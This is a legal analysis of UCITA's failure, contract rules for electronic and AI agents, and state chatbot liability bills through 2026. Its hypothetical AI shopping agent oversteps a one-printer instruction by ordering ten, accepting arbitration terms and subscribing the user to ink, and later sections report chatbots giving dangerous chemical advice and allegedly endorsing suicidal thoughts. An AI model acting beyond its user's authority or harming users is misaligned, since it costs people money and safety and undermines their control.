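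This rewarded states for keeping the act uniform as well as for enacting it. A state that added its own rules to UCITA, as Virginia and Maryland both freely did, lost only consistency with other states. E-SIGN also meant that a state that rejected UETA still had to recognize electronic signatures, under a federal rule it could not amend. Rejecting UCITA left a state with Article 2 and its own courts' decisions, which was what UCITA's opponents wanted.

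E-SIGN cannot account for all of UETA's success. California and Pennsylvania enacted versions in 1999, before Congress passed E-SIGN, and California made substantial changes. Even with E-SIGN's incentive to adopt UETA, Washington waited until 2020 and Illinois until 2021, and New York still has its own statute. Congress referred to UETA because the act was already available and fairly uncontroversial. A similar incentive for UCITA would have been much harder to write into federal law while half the attorneys general opposed the act.

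A federal decision also helped limited liability companies spread. Wyoming created the form in 1977 and Florida adopted it in 1982, but it became popular only after the Internal Revenue Service ruled in 1988 that such companies could be taxed as partnerships, as Carney recounts. Other states then adopted it. In both cases, a federal decision made a state law more valuable to the people who would use it. But neither law faced an organized group of businesses that expected it to cost them money.

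### Ahead of its time

The weaker part of Burnett's explanation is the claim that UCITA came too early. UETA dealt with new technology at the same time. Digital assets were at least as unfamiliar to most legislators in 2022 as software licences were in 1999, but about half the states enacted the UCC amendments on them within two and a half years.

Those amendments also faced political opposition from critics who claimed that they would help the federal government introduce a digital dollar. In March 2023, South Dakota's governor, Kristi Noem, vetoed a bill to enact them. The opposition slowed the amendments in some states but did not stop them elsewhere. Banks and other businesses that expected to use the new rules generally wanted them, so legislators did not hear the same complaints from both consumer groups and insurers.

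A better version of the timing argument is that the ULC gave up too soon. Texas did not enact the Trade Secrets Act until 2013, and Massachusetts did not enact it until 2018, almost four decades after the ULC first approved it. The UCC also started slowly. The ULC promoted UCITA for only four years and stopped active lobbying for part of that time. Razook, writing after the 2002 amendments, thought the revised act was an acceptable middle ground, preferable to both a complete redraft and the existing law.

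But states were slowly adopting the Trade Secrets Act, while none adopted UCITA after April 2000 and four blocked it. More time would have helped only if the ULC had been willing to change the rules that united the opposition. The 2002 amendments did not persuade the ABA's sections, and opponents of further bills would have been better organized than they had been in Virginia.

The political part of Burnett's explanation is largely true but not very informative. The Uniform Law Commission now says that support or opposition from key stakeholders significantly affects whether its acts are widely enacted, and this was already true in 1999. A drafting committee that wants states to enact its text has to take likely opposition into account, and UCITA's committee had heard from most of its future opponents before the vote.

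### The limits of eight cases

UCITA had nearly all the suspected faults at once, and the seven explanations overlap too much to separate by comparing only eight acts. For example, an unclear text gives opponents more to attack, and a broad scope creates more opponents. Most of the acts in the table are also clear successes or failures, so a sample that included acts with 10 or 20 enactments might lead to different conclusions.

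Researchers can learn more from a single act if enough states adopt it. Between 1906 and 1947, 34 states adopted the Uniform Sales Act, an early ULC act on sales of goods. Smythe's *Why Was the Uniform Sales Act Adopted in Some States but Not Others?* uses a statistical model to compare them with the states that did not. Manufacturing interests, the decisions of neighboring states and major transport routes all played an important role in adoption. The main holdouts were Southern states, most of which had poor links to the national transport network.

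The same method would not work for UCITA, because two enactments are too few to compare with 48 refusals. The enacting states' neighbors also behaved differently. North Carolina, which borders Virginia, and West Virginia, which borders both Virginia and Maryland, each passed a law against the act. Being close to an enacting state may have made the risk from a choice-of-law clause more visible, but two states are weak evidence.

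Carney raises the more general problem that interest-group theories are good for identifying the winners after a vote but much less useful for predicting them. In hindsight, it is easy to identify the insurers as the winners on UCITA. If 40 states had passed the act, people could have used the same theories to explain why Microsoft and AOL won.

In 2022, the ULC asked a committee to find out why its recent acts had succeeded or failed. The committee set out to count the introductions and enactments of every act approved since 2006, and planned to record each act's length, complexity, subject and stakeholder involvement. These data could be used to test several of the explanations for UCITA's failure on a much larger sample. The committee was also interviewing the people who had chaired the drafting. Burnett's letter is a reason for some caution about these interviews, because the leaders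 of a failed project may find it easier to blame politics than the text.

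## Contract rules for AI agents, 1999 to 2026

UCITA failed and the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA) succeeded, but both contained rules for contracts that computer programs make without a person checking each step. Large companies already bought supplies this way in 1999. For example, a car maker's computer could send an order when stocks ran low, and the supplier's computer could confirm it. Both acts called such a program an *electronic agent* and defined it in nearly the same words, as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to a message without human review at the time. UETA's official text lists UCITA among the sources of its definitions, so some of UCITA's vocabulary probably reached nearly every state through UETA.

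The definition also fits an *AI agent*, a present-day AI system that carries out tasks for a user, including purchases. The rules built on the definition are less certain to fit, because the drafters were mainly thinking of programs that followed preset instructions.

### UCITA's rules for programs

Under the main rule of the *Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act* (UCITA), section 107(d), a person who selected a program to make an agreement was bound by the program's operations, even if nobody knew about or reviewed them. The rule made no exception for a program that malfunctioned or went beyond its instructions. Some critics objected that programs built into software could accept terms without the customer's knowledge. The rule was still law in Virginia in July 2026, under the Code of Virginia's *Legal recognition of electronic record and authentication; use of electronic agents*.

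Under section 213 of UCITA, a business that wanted to rely on an electronic message had to prove that the message came from the other person or that person's electronic agent, or that agency law or some other law bound the person to it. The business could do this by showing that an agreed security procedure, such as a password or encryption, worked.

Under section 206, two electronic agents formed a contract if their operations indicated acceptance of an offer. A court could grant relief if those operations resulted from "fraud, electronic mistake, or the like", but the act did not define "electronic mistake".

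A person could also make a contract with a program. If the person added a term and had reason to know that the program could not react to it, the term did not become part of the contract. For example, a customer who typed "free delivery" into the address field of an order form in 1999 would not have been entitled to it. The same words typed to a retailer's AI chatbot might now become part of the contract, because the chatbot can respond to them.

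Under UCITA, programs as well as people had to have an opportunity to review terms. Section 112 provided that a program had this opportunity only if the terms were available in a way that would let a "reasonably configured electronic agent" react to them. If the program then signed, or did something else that indicated acceptance, its user had agreed to the terms. The act used a similar test to decide whether a term was conspicuous to a program, and it also counted a term as conspicuous if the program could not proceed without taking some action on it.

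The act did not define "reasonably configured". In 2002, NCCUSL's subcommittee on clarity proposed moving the rule into a separate section without defining the phrase. The test probably gave users some protection in 1999, when an ordering program might read a price in a fixed field but not a page of legal prose. An AI agent can read almost any text on a page, so nearly every term would now pass the test. Even text that a website shows to programs but hides from people might pass. It is also unclear whether a reasonably configured agent must only be able to read a term, or must also be able to refuse it or stop and ask its user.

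Section 214 gave consumers a defense for *electronic error*. Suppose a consumer meant to order one copy of a program but typed 11, and the site offered no reasonable way to catch or correct the error. The order did not bind the consumer if they notified the supplier promptly on learning of the error, returned or destroyed the copies, and had not used or benefited from them. No contract could remove this defense, even one that opted out of the rest of UCITA.

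### UETA's shorter rules

UETA's rules on automated contracts are all in section 14, a short section that the Massachusetts General Court enacted in the uniform wording as *Automated transactions; contracts*. Two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual was aware of their actions or the resulting terms. An electronic agent can also form a contract with an individual. The law that governs the contract determines its terms.

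Under section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a user cannot escape a contract merely because no human intended it at the moment of sale. According to the official comments, the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine. But section 14 provides only that programs *may* form a contract, and ordinary contract law determines whether they did in a particular case.

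Section 9 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, and the comments count the acts of a person's electronic agent as the person's own. One example in the comments is a computer programmed to order goods when inventory data fall within set limits. The comments do not discuss an order outside those limits. UETA's introduction states that machines bind the people who use them, whether or not anyone reviews the transaction, but section 9 leaves the effect of each record to its context and to other law.

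Under Section 10, an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with *another person's* electronic agent can avoid the result if that program gave no chance to prevent or correct the mistake. The conditions are much like those in UCITA, and the parties cannot remove the right by contract. The comments suggest that a seller show a confirmation screen, which would satisfy the section. The right does not cover errors made by the program itself. Those fall under the ordinary law of mistake, unless the parties had agreed on a security procedure that would have caught the error and only one of them used it.

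The drafters foresaw something like present-day AI. In their comments, they call an electronic agent a tool with "no independent volition of its own", whose user is generally responsible for the results. They add that programs might one day act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and that courts could then interpret the definition to recognize the new capabilities. They did not explain whether this would make the user more or less responsible for the program's acts.

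### The United Nations model law

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), which drafts commercial laws for countries to adopt, approved a Model Law on Automated Contracting in the summer of 2024. UNCITRAL's *Draft guide to enactment of the Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024) explains that the text covers systems whose output can vary even when the input is the same. The drafters avoided the word "autonomous" because it might imply that a program has a will of its own. They also allowed for systems run by a third party, as most AI agents are. UNCITRAL's earlier texts had assumed that a party to the contract operated the program or had someone operate it on its behalf.

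Article 5 prevents a court from refusing to enforce a contract solely because a program made it. Article 7 attributes a program's action to a person by whatever procedure the parties have agreed on. If they have not agreed on a procedure, the action is attributed to the person who used the program for that purpose. A court would look for the person with the strongest link to the action, considering who deployed the program, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The attribution stands even if the result was unexpected, but it does not determine who is liable.

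Article 8 deals with unexpected results, but countries may leave it out. Under this article, a business cannot rely on an action by the other side's program if two things are true:

1. The program's user could not reasonably have expected the action.
2. The business knew this, or ought to have known it.

UNCITRAL also considered a rule for determining what a program's user intended or knew, but left the question to judges. It dropped a proposed duty to disclose information about the system, leaving disclosure requirements to other laws.

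| Question | UCITA | UETA | UNCITRAL model law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does a program's act bind? | The person who selected the program to make agreements | The program's user, subject to context and other law | It is the act of the person using the system, but other law decides the consequences |
| When do two programs form a contract? | When their operations indicate acceptance | When ordinary contract law is satisfied | When ordinary contract law is satisfied |
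| Which terms can a program accept? | Those that a reasonably configured program could react to | Left to other law | Left to other law |
| What if a person makes an error? | A consumer can avoid the result if there was no reasonable way to correct it | An individual can avoid the result if the other side's program gave no chance to correct it | Left to other law |
| What if the program makes an error? | A court may grant relief | The law of mistake usually applies | The law of mistake applies, with article 8 as an optional addition |

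### Ten printers

Suppose a user in Ohio asks an AI agent run by a technology company to buy a printer for under $200. The agent finds one for $180 on a retailer's automated site and orders ten, for $1,800. It also ticks a box accepting terms that include an arbitration clause and subscribes the user to ink deliveries at $15 a month. The user learns all this when the printers arrive.

Printers are goods, so Article 2 and UETA govern the sale, and UCITA would not cover the hardware even in Maryland. In *Despatches from the Front*, Winn and Pullen (1999) thought that courts might still borrow UCITA's rules on electronic contracts for sales of goods. The UCITA answers below apply if a court has done so, or if the agent bought ten copies of a $180 program instead. The model law's answers apply if a legislature has enacted it.

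Formation is the easy part. Under all three texts, the user cannot avoid the contract just by pointing out that two programs made it.

The harder question is whether the agent had authority to order ten. A human assistant with the same instruction would have had *actual authority* to buy one printer. The retailer could hold the user to the whole order only if the user's own conduct had led it to reasonably believe that the assistant was authorized to order ten (*apparent authority*), or if the user later accepted the purchase knowing the facts. But agency law covers people and organizations that act for others, and a program is neither. The user may owe $1,800 if a court treats the AI agent as a tool, but may owe nothing if the court applies agency law by analogy, since the retailer never received an order for one printer.

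UCITA points towards the first result. The user selected the program to make an agreement, and section 107(d) then bound the user to the program's operations. The user could reply that they selected it to buy one printer, not to subscribe to ink, and that UCITA preserved agency law except where it displaced it. UETA leaves the question to other law. The model law would attribute the order to the user but would not displace agency law. The answer is unclear under UETA and the model law, and arguable even under UCITA.

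The user could instead argue mistake. UETA's error right probably does not help, because the user made no error in dealing with the retailer's site. Under the ordinary law of mistake, the user would usually have to show that the retailer had reason to know of the mistake, or that enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. The argument also fails if the user took on the risk of the mistake, and a court might find that someone who lets a program shop unsupervised has done so. Small offices do buy ten printers at a time, so the quantity alone may not have given the retailer reason to know. The same fact would make it hard to satisfy the second condition of article 8.

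UCITA's error defense was worded slightly differently from UETA's. It covered an error in a message that a consumer created "using an information processing system", and did not require that system to belong to the other party. An AI agent fits UCITA's definition of such a system. A consumer whose agent bought ten copies of a program might therefore have had a better defense under UCITA, which consumer groups opposed, than under UETA. But a court could decide that the agent created the message, not the consumer, which would leave only the court's general power to grant relief for an electronic mistake.

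The arbitration clause raises a different problem because the user never saw the page, though the agent could have read every word in a second. When people buy online, courts ask whether a reasonable user would have noticed the terms and understood that a click meant agreement. A court applying UETA could ask what a person would have noticed, ask what the program could read, or treat the program's click as the user's. UCITA would probably have bound the user, since the agent could read the clause and ticked the box. The model law leaves the question to other law. Section 8 of UETA offers one limited protection by making an electronic record unenforceable against a recipient if the sender prevented the recipient from storing or printing it.

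The retailer also has to comply with consumer law when it charges for the ink. A 2010 federal statute requires sellers to obtain a consumer's express informed consent before charging for an online subscription that renews automatically. It is unclear whether an AI agent can give that consent when the user knows nothing about the subscription. UCITA's original text might have let the agent consent under similar state laws, because it replaced their tests of consent with its own, which an electronic agent could meet under section 112. The model law preserves consumer protection law, and article 10 prevents a business from using automation as an excuse for breaking it.

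If the user can undo the purchase, they have to return the printers. Setting one up and printing with it could weaken a claim of mistake or look like acceptance of the order. A user who cannot undo the purchase is left with the retailer's returns policy and a possible claim against the company that runs the agent.

UETA gives the user no claim against that company, and according to UNCITRAL's guide, the model law does not affect any claim the user already has. In Virginia and Maryland, UCITA itself may govern the user's contract with the AI company. It covers *access contracts*, which are contracts to electronically access another person's computer system or get information from it, and a subscription to an online AI agent fits that definition. The company could then use UCITA's rules on excluding damages and, at least in Virginia, on disclaiming implied warranties. UCITA might therefore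 matter more to a dispute over the AI service than to the sale of the printers.

### Whether existing law is enough

*From Chatbot to Checkout*, by the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, argues that existing law, chiefly UETA, already covers AI agents that make purchases. It cites UETA's broad definition of an electronic agent and its rule that two programs can form a contract, and concludes that AI agents can probably bind their users to contracts.

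It also treats UETA's error right as a significant protection for those users, reading it to let an individual avoid a purchase made by an AI agent if the individual had no opportunity to prevent or correct an error. That is broader than the official comments, which limit the right to human errors made in dealing with the other side's program. The reading works better when the seller supplies the agent, because a shopper who types "10" instead of "1" into a retailer's own AI assistant has made a human error in dealing with another person's electronic agent.

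Some services fall between these cases. Amazon's "Buy For Me" feature buys goods from other merchants for a user, sending the merchants the user's payment details and address. The Future of Privacy Forum does not settle whether such a program is the electronic agent of the user, the platform or both. Whether section 10 applies could depend on the answer. A platform might also charge merchants to be listed or favor its own products, which the Future of Privacy Forum notes could violate antitrust or consumer protection law. Either practice would also make it harder to treat the program as the user's agent alone.

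The Future of Privacy Forum's practical argument is stronger. Companies that offer AI agents already use confirmation prompts, alerts and limits on purchase size, and they can log what an agent did and why. If the agent had asked "Order ten printers for $1,800 and subscribe to ink?", the user would have said no. Companies are also developing technical standards that let an agent show a retailer the limits of its authority. If the retailer's system had received a $200 limit, the retailer could hardly claim it reasonably believed the agent could spend $1,800. The same message would help the user prove mistake, or satisfy article 8 if that article were in force.

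These safeguards are less effective for the detailed terms of a contract. A prompt can show the price and quantity, but few users will read an arbitration clause in it. Prompts also make agents less useful, so companies will probably want fewer prompts as agents improve. A company may also try to place all responsibility on the user in its own terms, though Future of Privacy Forum notes that a court might find such a disclaimer unconscionable.

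Bridget McCormack, president of the American Arbitration Association and its international division, the AAA-ICDR, and David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, are less optimistic. AAA-ICDR's *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?* (April 2026) summarizes their paper. They argue that courts and regulators will apply doctrines not designed for autonomous AI agents, with results that are likely to be "costly, fragmented, and unpredictable". They do not expect normal market evolution to solve the problem. Earlier online commerce became reliable, they argue, because it had legal and operational structures in which people gave consent and took responsibility. When two AI agents make a deal at high speed, it may be hard to establish afterwards what they agreed to and on whose authority.

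The association provides arbitration services, so it has an interest in persuading companies to settle these questions outside the courts. McCormack and Hoffman also want the companies and institutions that build this kind of commerce to design its legal infrastructure. This proposal does not support a uniform act, and it would leave consumers with whatever terms those companies chose.

The two sides disagree less than they appear to. The Future of Privacy Forum is mainly right that a program can make a valid contract, while McCormack and Hoffman ask what happens when the contract is not what the user wanted. The printer example supports them on that point, since UETA leaves nearly every disputed question to other law. Their prediction of fragmented results is harder to assess. Courts settled on much the same test for human assent to online terms, though their results have not been consistent.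 They may do the same for AI agents, but only after users and companies have paid for enough lawsuits.

UNCITRAL's work in 2026 does not fill these gaps. In a note for the commission's session of June 29 to July 10, the secretariat outlined a plan to combine six electronic commerce texts, including the 2024 model law, into one (UNCITRAL, 2026). A working group had already warned against redrafting existing provisions, so the main aim is to make the texts consistent and easier for countries to enact. The draft would not affect consumer protection law or laws on the use of automated systems.

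### Differences between states and shared uncertainty

Some of the questions in the printer example have different answers in different states, and a uniform act helps most with those. But the hardest questions are about equally unclear in every state.

| Question | Does the answer differ between states? |
|---|---|
| Can programs form a contract? | Hardly, because UETA or E-SIGN recognizes such contracts everywhere |
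| Can a person undo a typing error made on an automated site? | Yes, because New York has not enacted UETA's error right |
| What if an AI agent buys software? | Yes, because Virginia and Maryland have UCITA |
| What consent does a renewing subscription need? | Yes, because many states have their own renewal laws |
| Does an order that exceeds the user's instructions bind the user? | No, it is unclear everywhere |
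| When should a seller realize that a program has made a mistake? | No, it is unclear everywhere |
| When does a program have adequate notice of terms? | Mostly unclear, except under UCITA |
| Whose electronic agent is a platform's shopping assistant? | No, it is unclear everywhere |

The existing differences among state laws are a fairly weak reason for a new act. New York could give its residents the error right by enacting UETA. Virginia's code contains both UETA and UCITA, so different rules may apply when an AI agent buys software for a Virginia user than when it buys a printer. Virginia and Maryland could end that difference by repealing UCITA's rules on electronic agents. Renewal laws vary more widely, but they apply to subscriptions in general, and some states may have chosen stricter rules on purpose. A uniform rule limited to consent through AI agents could leave those laws in place.

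On the unclear questions, the states have no conflicting rules for a uniform act to reconcile. The argument for an act is that state courts may give different answers later, especially as UETA's comments invite judges to decide how its definition applies to autonomous programs. But Section 6 of UETA reduces this risk by directing courts to apply the act in a way that promotes uniformity among the states that enact it, so a judge in Ohio has a reason to follow a sound decision from Massachusetts. Section 6 helps less with authority and mistake, because UETA leaves both to each state's general law.

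Authority is therefore the best candidate for a uniform rule, and mistake by a user's own program is a close second. The ULC would also find it hardest to stay neutral on these two questions, because any rule would decide whether the user, the retailer or the AI company pays for the nine unwanted printers.

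## State AI liability rules and attempts to align them, 2024 to 2026

The ten printers caused a financial loss but no injury. When an AI system injures a person, the claim usually falls under tort law. State legislators have begun to propose special *private liability* rules for such injuries, under which the injured person sues for compensation. They have also given AI companies *regulatory duties*, such as publishing safety plans, which an attorney general or agency can enforce with penalties even if nobody has been harmed.

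Suppose a hardware retailer in Ohio puts a chatbot on its website, using an AI system that a California company built. The California company is the *developer* and the retailer is the *deployer*. A customer asks how to clear a drain, and the chatbot recommends mixing two products. The mixture gives off a poisonous gas that injures the customer and a visiting neighbor.

### Negligence and product liability

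The customer could sue either company for negligence, but would have to prove that it failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. That is hard when the evidence is in the developer's records and nobody can say exactly why the chatbot gave that answer. A product liability claim may be easier to prove. Product liability makes manufacturers and sellers pay for injuries from defective products, and it is sometimes *strict*, meaning the injured person does not have to prove carelessness.

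Mazzarella and Metzger (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Product Liability*, describe three kinds of defect:

- A manufacturing defect is a dangerous departure from the product's specifications.
- A design defect makes a product unreasonably dangerous even if the maker built it as planned.
- A warning defect is a lack of instructions that would have let the user avoid the danger.

Manufacturing defects are hard to identify in AI because nobody can inspect a trained model against its specifications. The chatbot's advice looks more like a design defect, and state courts already disagree about how to judge those. Some treat a design claim as a form of negligence, while others ask what a consumer would reasonably have expected. A customer surely expects a shop's chatbot not to recommend making poison gas, but a developer that had tested its system thoroughly might still win under the negligence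 approach. The developer could also blame a retailer that had added its own data or changed the settings.

### Whether a chatbot is a product

Product liability law helps the customer only if the chatbot is a product. The ALI's 1998 restatement of product liability law defines products mainly as tangible things and excludes services. In 1991, a federal appeals court similarly held that the ideas in a book were not a product, so an encyclopedia's publisher was not strictly liable to two people who had eaten poisonous mushrooms after consulting it.

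Fortnow and Kim argue in *Contract and Commercial Law Challenges with AI Products and Services* that tangibility is the wrong test for what counts as a product. The test made sense when few consumers bought software, but it would now leave consumers exposed to the harms that product liability law exists to address. Under it, a carmaker's driving software would count as part of a product, while a chatbot that gave equally dangerous instructions through a browser might not.

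The best-known ruling concerns a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide after using a chatbot on the Character.AI app. His mother sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, and Google. In May 2025, a federal trial court in Florida let the product liability claims go ahead. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product?* explains that the court treated the app as a product for claims about alleged defects in its design, but not for claims about ideas or expressions within it. The company agreed to settle in January 2026, which left the broader questions open, according to the law firm McGuireWoods.

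The court's distinction would be hard to apply to the poison gas claim. The claim concerns design if the customer complains that the developer released a chatbot with no filter for dangerous chemical advice, but it resembles the mushroom book claim if the customer complains that the advice was wrong. A good lawyer for the customer would object to the missing filter, and the developer would argue that the complaint was really about the advice.

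Other cases have not settled the matter. In March 2026, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features that harmed young users, but the court declined to extend product liability to social media, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. In October, OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that OpenAI argued ChatGPT is not a product.

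A larger test may come in San Francisco, where a state court coordinated twelve cases in February 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave users information about how to harm themselves. The order, Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), combines suits from Los Angeles and San Francisco, so one ruling on whether ChatGPT is a product could affect all of them, though it would not bind courts in other states.

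### A strict-liability bill and its copies

A legislature can settle whether chatbots are products by declaring that they are. New Jersey's Assembly Bill A5607, which three members introduced on October 5, 2026, would do this. *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (Giella, 2026) reports that the bill would also require a company that provides a chatbot to ensure that using it does not injure a user. The company could be liable even if it had taken all reasonable care, and even if it had not supplied the chatbot directly to the user. The Assembly's public safety committee voted 5–1–1 to approve the bill on October 19, and it went to the Appropriations Committee.

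The wording comes from a model bill by three advocacy groups, the Consumer Federation of America, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and Fairplay. *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026) compares chatbots with a charger that starts a fire or an airbag that fails in a crash. The bill's endorsers include the Virginia Citizens Consumer Council, which in 2000 asked Virginia to exempt consumers from UCITA.

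The bill would go further than the comparison with a charger suggests. Someone whose house is burned down by a charger still has to show that the charger was defective, but the model bill's main liability clause does not mention defects. It covers any injury that the provider caused a user through the use of its chatbot, and it does not define "injury". Suppose a chatbot correctly explains how to prune a tree, and the user falls off the ladder. The provider could not defend itself by showing that the advice was sound, so it would have to argue that the chatbot did not cause the fall.

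The clause protects only users. The Ohio neighbor never used the chatbot, so the neighbor would have to rely on a separate clause that treats chatbots as products in product liability actions, and would have to prove a defect in the usual way.

The model bill also defines a provider as anyone who creates, distributes or otherwise makes available a chatbot, which covers both the developer and the retailer. It does not divide damages between them. A small retailer could owe damages for a system it could not inspect, and its contract with the developer might prevent it from recovering the money.

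Legislators began changing the text almost at once. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* reports that bills in Arizona and Vermont were based on the model and that the groups were talking to legislators in eight more states. Illinois legislators considered the liability clauses as a separate bill, the *Chatbot Provider Liability Act* (2026). The table compares the January model with two bills that share its liability wording.

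| Subject | Model bill | Illinois HB5044 | New Jersey A5607 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability despite all reasonable care | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How long a provider may keep chat logs | Usually up to 10 years | No rule | Usually up to two years |
| What users can recover for privacy violations | $5,000 per violation, or their actual losses if greater | No rule | Their actual losses |
| Legal fees for successful users | For privacy and disclosure violations | For injuries | For violations of specified requirements |

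A later version of the model bill, Fairplay's *People First Chatbot Bill* (2026), adds safety-by-design requirements on compulsive use, suicidality and emotional dependence, so states that copy the model at different times may start from different texts.

The Illinois bill went back to the House Rules Committee on March 27 (Illinois General Assembly, *HB5044*, 2026). In testimony dated May 1, the technology trade group NetChoice (2026) argued that treating AI systems as products was a basic error and that the state's fraud and negligence laws already held bad actors accountable. Those laws apply to chatbots, but they require an injured user to prove deceit or carelessness, and the bill would remove that requirement.

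Chatbot companies would also lose some common defenses. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for practitioners, explains that Illinois defendants have defeated lawsuits by arguing that they sold a service, that they were innocent sellers of someone else's product, or that the state's courts lacked jurisdiction over them. It predicts that current trends will narrow these defenses, and describes the pending bills as extending existing liability to companies that had assumed it did not apply to them.

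### Competing bills

Giella explains that another New Jersey bill, A5090, would impose a civil penalty of $20,000 per violation on generative AI platforms that did not prevent certain kinds of harm, but would give companies that had made reasonable efforts a defense. If both bills passed, a company's precautions could protect it from the state's penalty but not from an injured user's claim under the other bill.

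Illinois and New York legislators have instead proposed liability for wrong information. BillTrack50's *NY S05668* (2025) describes a New York bill that would make a chatbot's proprietor liable for misleading, incorrect, contradictory or harmful information that causes financial loss or other demonstrable harm. Illinois's SB3368 uses much of the same language but would let the proprietor escape liability by correcting the information and substantially curing the harm within 30 days of learning about it, according to the bill's text from the Illinois General Assembly. That provision works when a chatbot misquotes a refund policy, but it would do little for someone who inhaled poison gas because of a chatbot's wrong information.

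Companies have promoted the terms they prefer. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* describes similar bills in six states that limit victims' lawsuits, the most restrictive of which allows only the attorney general to sue. All except Georgia's contain an exception for web applications that could exempt Meta or Google. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) likewise reports that technology companies are trying to shape state safety rules to exclude some of their key products. Film studios and publishers won exclusions from UCITA in much the same way, but the companies now seeking exceptions make the products that the bills are meant to regulate.

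*Citizens Group Says 25 States Are Eyeing AI Chatbot Laws* (Hanson, 2026) cites a tracker that in April counted 25 states considering liability for chatbot companies and three that had already enacted protections. *Common Chatbot Provisions* (Future of Privacy Forum, 2026), a survey of laws and bills, gives New York, Virginia and Washington as examples of liability that companies cannot disclaim. It gives California, New York and Washington as examples of a private right to sue, and Tennessee as an example of a proposal to create a serious felony.

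### Duties that the state enforces

Legislatures have found it easier to agree on disclosure. Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon and Washington enacted rules for companion chatbots, which simulate friendship or romance, according to MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026). Most such bills require companies to tell users that they are talking to a machine. New York and Washington also require a reminder every three hours in long conversations, and a company can satisfy both kinds of rule with one setting.

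Other laws apply to frontier developers, the companies that build the most powerful AI systems. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers and lets the state seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and gives them 72 hours to report an incident. Its fines reach $1 million for a first violation.

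Illinois's SB 315 is similar and also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028.

Developers can manage these differences. If a developer identifies a reportable incident at noon on March 1, 2027, New York's deadline is noon on March 4 and California's is March 16. The developer can prepare one report in three days and send it to both states. Likewise, an audit for Illinois can cover a system that the developer offers everywhere. The strictest state's rules become the national standard, and complying with the other states' rules adds little cost.

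As passed, Colorado's 2024 act applied to developers and deployers of AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care, and required them to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. It covered a local employer that used a hiring program as well as the company that made it. Only the attorney general could enforce it. In 2025, legislators postponed its start from February 2026 to June 30, 2026. The act would have reached thousands of ordinary businesses, so it had many more potential opponents than laws on frontier AI models, which affect a few very large developers.

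Other states continue to add requirements. Law360's *State Privacy & AI Watch* reported in June 2026 that Connecticut had enacted laws on consumer data and AI.

A regulatory duty can also affect private lawsuits. If a developer publishes a safety framework and then ignores it, an injured person can use the framework as evidence of what the developer considered careful. But the duty does not compensate injured people. If California collects $1 million because a developer reported the drain incident late, the customer and the neighbor still have to sue for their medical bills.

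### Terms that waive liability

The customer in Ohio may have clicked "I agree" before using the chatbot. Fortnow and Kim describe a "contracts trap", in which companies use standard terms to escape the liability that commercial and tort law would otherwise impose. Under its terms in August 2023, OpenAI supplied its services "as is" and limited its total liability to the greater of $100 or what the customer had paid for the service in the previous 12 months. Unless users opted out within 30 days, they had to take disputes to private arbitration and could not join a class action.

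If such a limit applied to the drain chatbot, a customer who had used it for free and faced $40,000 in hospital bills could recover only $100. A court's decision to enforce the limit may depend on whether it considers the chatbot a product or a service. Sellers generally cannot use a disclaimer to defeat a product liability claim for physical injury from a new product. Courts are more willing to enforce limits on liability for services, although many refuse if the company was grossly negligent.

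Fortnow and Kim propose applying product liability law to all AI systems, whether or not a court would call them products. They would also apply the UCC to AI products, and by analogy to AI services where appropriate. Under their proposal, courts would not enforce standard terms for AI products as contracts, except for the provisions that set out the licence and permitted uses. They see a stronger case for this with generative AI than with an online spreadsheet, because a chatbot can produce harmful content that its user did not intend.

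The proposal on standard terms covers too much. A limit on liability for a customer's lost profits is different from one that leaves an injured person with $100. Without limits, a developer that charges $20 a month could owe millions to a business that relied on one wrong forecast, and it would probably raise its prices or refuse such customers. A rule against waiving liability for death and physical injury would protect the people with the most to lose while leaving businesses free to bargain over financial losses.

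Some legislators have considered rules against liability waivers. Illinois's SB3368 would prevent a chatbot's proprietor from disclaiming liability through a notice to consumers. The January version of the advocacy groups' model bill does not expressly ban waivers, so a developer might argue that its contract terms displaced the new duty. UCITA's critics similarly argued that contract terms could displace the act's default rules.

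State legislatures have less power over arbitration clauses. The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 overrides state rules that single out arbitration agreements for unfavorable treatment. A state could preserve the customer's claim against the developer but could not simply ban AI companies from requiring that it be arbitrated. The neighbor, who did not agree to any contract, could normally go to court.

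### Why injury law is harder to make uniform

Contract and injury law differ mainly in how they treat people like the neighbor. A developer can use a choice-of-law clause to put its customers under one state's law, but the clause does not bind the neighbor, who never agreed to it. If the neighbor lives in Kentucky and breathed the gas in Ohio, a court has to decide which state's rules apply, and the developer cannot control that decision in advance.

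This makes uniformity more valuable in injury law, but also harder to negotiate. Most of UCITA's rules were defaults that parties could change by contract. A rule on compensating strangers has to be mandatory because the people it affects have had no chance to bargain, so anyone who dislikes it must defeat or amend the bill.

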